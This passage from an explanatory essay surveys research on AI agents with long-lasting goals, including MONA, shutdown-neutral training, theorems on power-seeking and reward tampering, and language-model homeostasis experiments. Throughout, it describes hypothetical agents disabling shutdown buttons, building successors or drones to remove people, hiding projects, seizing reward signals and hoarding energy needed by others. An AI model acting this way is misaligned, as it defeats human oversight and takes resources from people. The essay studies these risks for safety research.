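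A MONA agent won't discover good strategies that nobody can see the point of in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which looked like a blunder and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. This limitation matters more for long goals, because people are much worse at judging what will help in a century than what will help next week. MONA also doesn't prevent harmful single actions that earn a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

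### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Neither of these designs deals directly with an agent that has long-term goals and might resist being switched off. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows why this is difficult. Under some innocuous-seeming conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the greater the losses it will accept, and an agent with a lasting-state goal is about as patient as an agent can be.

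His proposed solution keeps the agent patient but removes its preferences about how long it runs. An agent's trajectory is its whole history, from start to shutdown. He wants to train agents that have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Their preferences would then be incomplete, as everyday preferences can be. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to mint without.

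Suppose the car stays red only while the AI is running. If the AI leaves its shutdown button alone, it is equally likely to run for one year or ten. Disabling the button would raise the chance of running for ten years to 90% but take up 1% of its guarding time. An agent with the "count" function compares an average of 5.5 red years with an average of about 9.0, and disables the button. The neutral agent considers each length separately. If it runs for one year, disabling the button gives it 0.99 red years instead of 1, and if it runs for ten, 9.9 instead of 10. Disabling the button is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't change its chances of being shut down.

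But the agent is neutral only about how long it runs. Among trajectories of equal length, it could still prefer those in which a car stays red forever, including after its own shutdown. It would then want a vault, guards and fuel, like any other agent guarding the car, and would especially want defences that work without it. It might also build a drone to remove somebody in its way. Thornley's main reply to such worries is that the agent would usually do these things openly. Hiding them would help the agent only if people would otherwise fight its projects but leave it running, and they would more probably just shut it down.

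Shutting down the agent may not be enough if it has already built successors. He accepts that it is hard to ensure that an agent always prefers successors that also allow shutdown. He argues that the easiest successor to make is an exact copy, which would share the agent's neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to build other kinds in secret. His argument seems plausible for digital copies, but less so for a simple automatic gun at the garage door, which needs no preferences. So far, he and his co-authors have shown that the training method works in simple reinforcement learning agents.

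In the disease example, this is the least restrictive design. The agent can plan a century ahead, learn from results and build things that last, but it makes no effort to keep itself running for the sake of the goal. If a new government switches it off, only other people and any defences it has left behind will keep the disease away.

With all three designs, people have to look after part of the lasting goal. This can work well when protection takes few resources. Smallpox has stayed eradicated since the late 1970s without any official having to care about the distant future. But if there is a 1% chance each decade that people forget, run out of money or stop caring, the arrangement will probably fail within 1,000 years, however well the AI does its work.

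## What formal models and experiments show

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents would gather resources. Their theorems are relevant to goals about lasting states only if something in the model can undo the desired state after the agent achieves it. Without that possibility, a model can show that an agent needs resources to paint a car, but not to protect the paint afterward.

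### Stripping other regions for resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. Some actions require resources, such as energy or technology, and some produce them. The agent eventually halts, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value.

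Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, and can gain resources there without permanently using up any of its own. If those resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes them. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the people's region, as long as the most it could lose there is smaller than the improvement elsewhere. If the resources would bring no improvement, taking them and leaving them are both optimal.

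Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. An agent wants bits set to 1. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 uses one unit of energy, and the agent gets energy by burning other bits, which destroys them. If it values every region except one and has enough bits to change elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one.

An agent that cares about only one region behaves differently. Suppose there are ten regions of 100 bits each, and the agent wants every bit in one of them to be 1. If 40 of those bits start at 0, it needs 40 units of energy, which it gets by burning 40 of the 900 bits in the other regions. It has no use for the remaining 860.

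The agent's need for resources becomes open-ended only if the finished region can decay. Suppose one of the region's bits flips back to 0 every ten steps, and the agent wants the region to stay complete for as long as possible. Burning one bit elsewhere then keeps the region complete for ten more steps, so the agent burns all 860 and gets 8,600 steps. Any agent that has to maintain something at a constant rate needs fuel in the same way. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent values only the final state, so it could set the last bit to 1 and halt.

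The model is also deterministic. The agent knows what every action will do, so a fence either stops all the coming threats or it doesn't, and if one fence is enough, a second adds nothing. The argument about the red car depends on a chance of failure that shrinks with each additional unit of resources but never reaches zero. Resources also can't do harm in the model, whereas a real guardian that gathers too much may alarm its neighbours.

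Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reply to people who expect a powerful AI to leave the Earth alone because space contains far more energy. They argue that the AI could take both, and that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. This reply is good if the AI still has a use for more energy. But a guardian with 40 units in the halving case has only about a 9 in a billion chance of losing its car within a million years. Even unlimited energy couldn't improve its prospects by more than that, so the theorem would no longer apply if the agent cared about the people's region more than 9 billionths as much as its main goal.

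### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues ask what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if we didn't know its goal. They use a Markov decision process, which is a finite list of states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. To find out what "most" goals favour, they shuffle the numbers among the states and compare how often each action is best.

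Turner and colleagues' most general results concern agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Only where such an agent ends up matters to its choice. Suppose it stands at a fork where the left path leads to one room in which it can stay forever, and the right path leads to three such rooms. If the rewards are shuffled at random among the rooms, the best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so going right is best in 75% of the shuffles. With 999 rooms on the right, it is best in 99.9%.

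Shutdown is like the room on the left because it is a single state the agent can never leave. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding it. The same holds for dying in the video game Pac-Man, even if we replace the usual score with an arbitrary one.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach one room has an expected reward of 1/2. With two rooms the expected reward is 2/3, and with k rooms it is k/(k + 1). A second room adds about 0.17, but the hundredth adds only about 0.0001, so even in this model an extra option can add very little.

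Nothing can force the agent out of the state it has chosen, because by definition some action keeps it there with certainty. In a terminal state such as shutdown, every action does. If one of the available states is "the car is red" and the agent wants only that, it goes there and stays. It doesn't guard the car, because the model includes no one who might repaint it.

The theorems allow for chance events, so we can add one. Suppose that a vandal paints the car blue in 1% of steps if the garage is unguarded and 0.01% if it is guarded, and that repainting takes one step. The car is red 99.01% of the time without guards and 99.99% with them, so an agent that wants it red as much of the time as possible prefers the guards. If the car can't be repainted, it eventually turns blue for good either way. The average reward over unlimited time is then zero with or without guards, so the agent is indifferent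 between them, as it is under the "always" function when there is a floor on the hazard.

A model with a finite list of states also can't include defences that grow forever, such as the slowly growing schedules that gave the car a 98% chance of lasting forever. Either the agent can reach a position from which loss is impossible, or it is certain to lose the car eventually. Such a model therefore can't show how fast a guardian's needs would grow.

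A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to agents that don't act optimally, provided changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes. This brings the theory closer to real AI systems, but it still doesn't measure how much defence a particular goal requires.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose rewards at random, and that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power would disempower others. Thorstad objects that theorems like theirs don't establish a catastrophic degree of power-seeking. The theorems also leave a gap for lasting-state goals, because they average over goals in a fixed environment, whereas a guardian has a fixed goal and is uncertain about what might happen to the car.

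### A fixed goal in an uncertain world

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate three meanings of "power" that arguments about AI often run together:

- **Resource control power** is the ability to direct resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The US president has a lot of it.
- **Goal robust power** is being well placed to achieve a particular goal in many different circumstances.
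- **Goal agnostic power** is being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals, which is useful for predicting an agent whose goal we don't know.

Defending a state calls for goal robust power. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. That person has more goal robust power because they can still reach the airport if the bus breaks down. Another example is a chess player who takes control of the centre early, before knowing how they will win.

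On one view, AI systems with distant goals can be expected to seek robustness, but it doesn't follow that they would seize resources from people. That depends on the goal and on what else the AI can do. For example, an AI that calculates the digits of π could turn the universe into computers, but other AIs, alien civilisations or cosmic accidents might destroy the computers. Seeding the galaxy with tough microorganisms engineered to do the calculation might be more robust. The AI might also prefer a healthy economy that keeps producing better computer chips to direct control of the factories.

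The example shows that an outcome can be robust without power over people, but microbes spread across a galaxy still use a galaxy's worth of planets. Levinstein and Rushing count only resources that matter to humanity, so by their definition a guardian could take every uninhabited star without gaining any resource control power. Their paper is mainly about whether people lose what they have, which is a separate question from whether an AI needs a great deal.

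Levinstein and Rushing think an AI might turn on people if it saw humans, or another AI that humans could build, as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also need. A permanent goal makes both conditions more likely, since threats have more time to appear and the AI needs more fuel. Their personal estimate is a 25% probability that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They give no formula for how much robustness a given amount of resources provides.

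Tarsney's model is easier to adapt to defence. It represents an agent's future as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. A break-in can be a chance event, and "the car stayed red" can be an outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. If an extra resource would improve an agent's chances whatever it wanted, any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would prefer to have it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

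Tarsney warns that few real resources help with every goal, and gives an example where an agent's goal determines which kind of power is more useful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25%, with the remaining 75% split equally among the other nine. If nine outcomes are good and one is terrible, the agent prefers to rule out the terrible one. If only one outcome is good, it prefers the 25% chance, because ruling out a bad outcome would give the good one a chance of only about 11%.

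A guardian whose car is already red has more use for the power to prevent things. It needs to stop a few kinds of event, and the ability to win elections or cure diseases is useful only if it helps protect the car. Absolute power would be enough to protect the car, but complete control of its colour alone would work just as well.

Tarsney also shows that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and would all accept any topping that one of them suggested, they all have complete power over the order at the same time. Likewise, if nobody wants to repaint the car, its guardian and its neighbours can all have what they want. The guardian has to compete for power once somebody wants the car blue and won't give way. A guardian that plans for a million years has to allow for the possibility that such a person might appear, even if its present neighbours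 don't care.

### Taking control of the reward

An AI trained by reinforcement learning has to infer its goal from its rewards. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) study an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They find that the agent can never distinguish the reward from the outcome the reward is meant to indicate.

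Suppose the car's owner sends the AI a reward of 1 whenever the car is red. The AI's experience fits two theories equally well: that red cars are good, and that receiving a 1 is good. If the AI tampers with the signal so that a 1 arrives while the car is blue, only the second theory implies that the outcome is good. Even then, no observation can refute the second theory, so the AI may settle on it, which gives it a reason to take control of the signal.

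If it does, and it cares about future rewards, it wants the 1s to keep arriving, as Byrnes's hypothetical AI wanted somebody to keep pressing its button. It then has a reason to defend the 1s against people who want to restore the original signal. This argument therefore includes opponents, which are missing from the model of regions and from the rooms at the end of the corridor.

According to a University of Oxford account of the paper, if two assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. One of the paper's assumptions, as summarised in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

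An agent that controls its reward would take all available energy to protect it only if the conditions from the argument about the car also hold here. Further energy has to keep lowering the risk, no other aim can give the agent a reason to stop, and the agent has to care about the distant future.

An idealised reward maximiser aims only to maximise reward, so it would devote a power station to even a one-in-a-trillion gain in safety. If it had already beaten everyone, taking the energy wouldn't risk provoking a war. But more energy might not protect it against a flaw that all its hardware shared.

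How far ahead the agent looks depends on how developers build it. BoMAI, Cohen's earlier sealed-room design, is short-sighted, so it has no reason to secure energy for next year. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness and several other possible remedies, including quantilization, and explain their main concerns about these remedies.

An agent that wanted its reward to last as long as possible would do better to store the energy and use it slowly, but farmers would still lose their sunlight.

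### Language models that have to keep a quantity steady

Researchers can study how current AI systems maintain a condition, even though these systems can't take over a power grid to protect a car. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in simple simulations that run for many steps. Some tasks involve homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a healthy level, as the body does with its temperature. Too much is as bad as too little. The model maintains one such quantity in some tasks and several at once in others.

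In another task, each extra unit of a good always adds value, but less than the one before, so the model should divide its efforts between the goods. For example, if the score is the square root of one good plus the square root of another, 50 units of each score 14.1, while 100 units of one and none of the other score 10. A further task involves using a resource sustainably. The models receive their rewards as text after every step, which shows them when they are doing badly.

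Pihlakas and Kuriakose report systematic failures that resemble those of a runaway optimiser, a system that keeps increasing one thing at the expense of everything else. The models typically did well at first, but some later began to increase a single quantity without limit, even when the task had a target level or several objectives to balance. Some also started repeating their own earlier pattern of actions.

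The apparent hoarding is probably closer to drift than to stockpiling for protection, because the models start with the right behaviour and then move away from it. A sensible guardian might keep a reserve in case of shortage, but in the homeostasis tasks any excess lowers the score immediately. The text was still far shorter than the models could take in, so they hadn't run out of room for the instructions. However, a model can fail to use parts of a long text well before it reaches that limit, so poor attention may still be part of the cause.

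Varying the disturbances would be one way to tell these explanations apart. The homeostasis simulations occasionally change the quantity themselves, whatever the model does. If a model overshoots to guard against these changes, it should overshoot more when they are larger or more frequent. If it is only repeating itself, their size should make little difference.

The results also may not hold for later models, since the tests first appeared in September 2025. In the stock-trading tests by Menon and colleagues, newer models drifted much less than an older one, at least when they started with a clean record.

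Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model has lasting-state goals. The disturbances don't adapt to what the model does the way an opponent would. Keeping a number steady in a short simulation also doesn't require the model to build up defences or take anything from others. Most importantly, the models are following instructions, and a model that keeps a number near its target because it was prompted to may not want the number to stay there after the session ends.

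### A more direct test

A better experiment would let an AI choose how much defence to acquire. Suppose a simulated car has a 1% chance of being lost at each step, and the AI can take any number of units of defence before the simulation starts. It scores 1 if the car stays red for the required time and loses 0.001 for each unit it takes. The experimenters tell it exactly how well the defences work. An agent that maximised its expected score would take the following amounts.

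| What the AI has to do | Units taken, halving | Units taken, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
| Make the car red once (already done) | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it red for 1 step | 3 | 2 |
| Keep it red for 100 steps | 9 | 30 |
| Keep it red for 10,000 steps | 16 | about 260 |

An AI that took 200 units to guard the car for 100 steps would be hoarding. One that took nine units regardless of the time span would be ignoring how risk accumulates. The most interesting version would remove the penalty of 0.001. The instructions would then give the AI no reason to stop taking units, so any restraint would have to come from the AI itself.

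The experimenters could also give some of the units to simulated villagers who need them, to see whether the AI takes those too and whether it does so more often when the car has to last longer. In other runs, a second AI could try to turn the car blue and learn from each failed attempt. If the guardian could disable this opponent, the experimenters could compare how often it did so for short and long goals.

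None of this would show whether the AI wanted the car to stay red for its own sake. To test that, the experimenters could train a model on many guarding tasks and then give it an unrelated job, such as tidying the garage, with no instructions about the car. If the model used some of its time and resources to protect the paint, even though this lowered its tidying score, that would be some evidence that training had given it a goal of its own. The experimenters could then tell the model that the job would end in an hour and see whether it tried to leave a guard behind.
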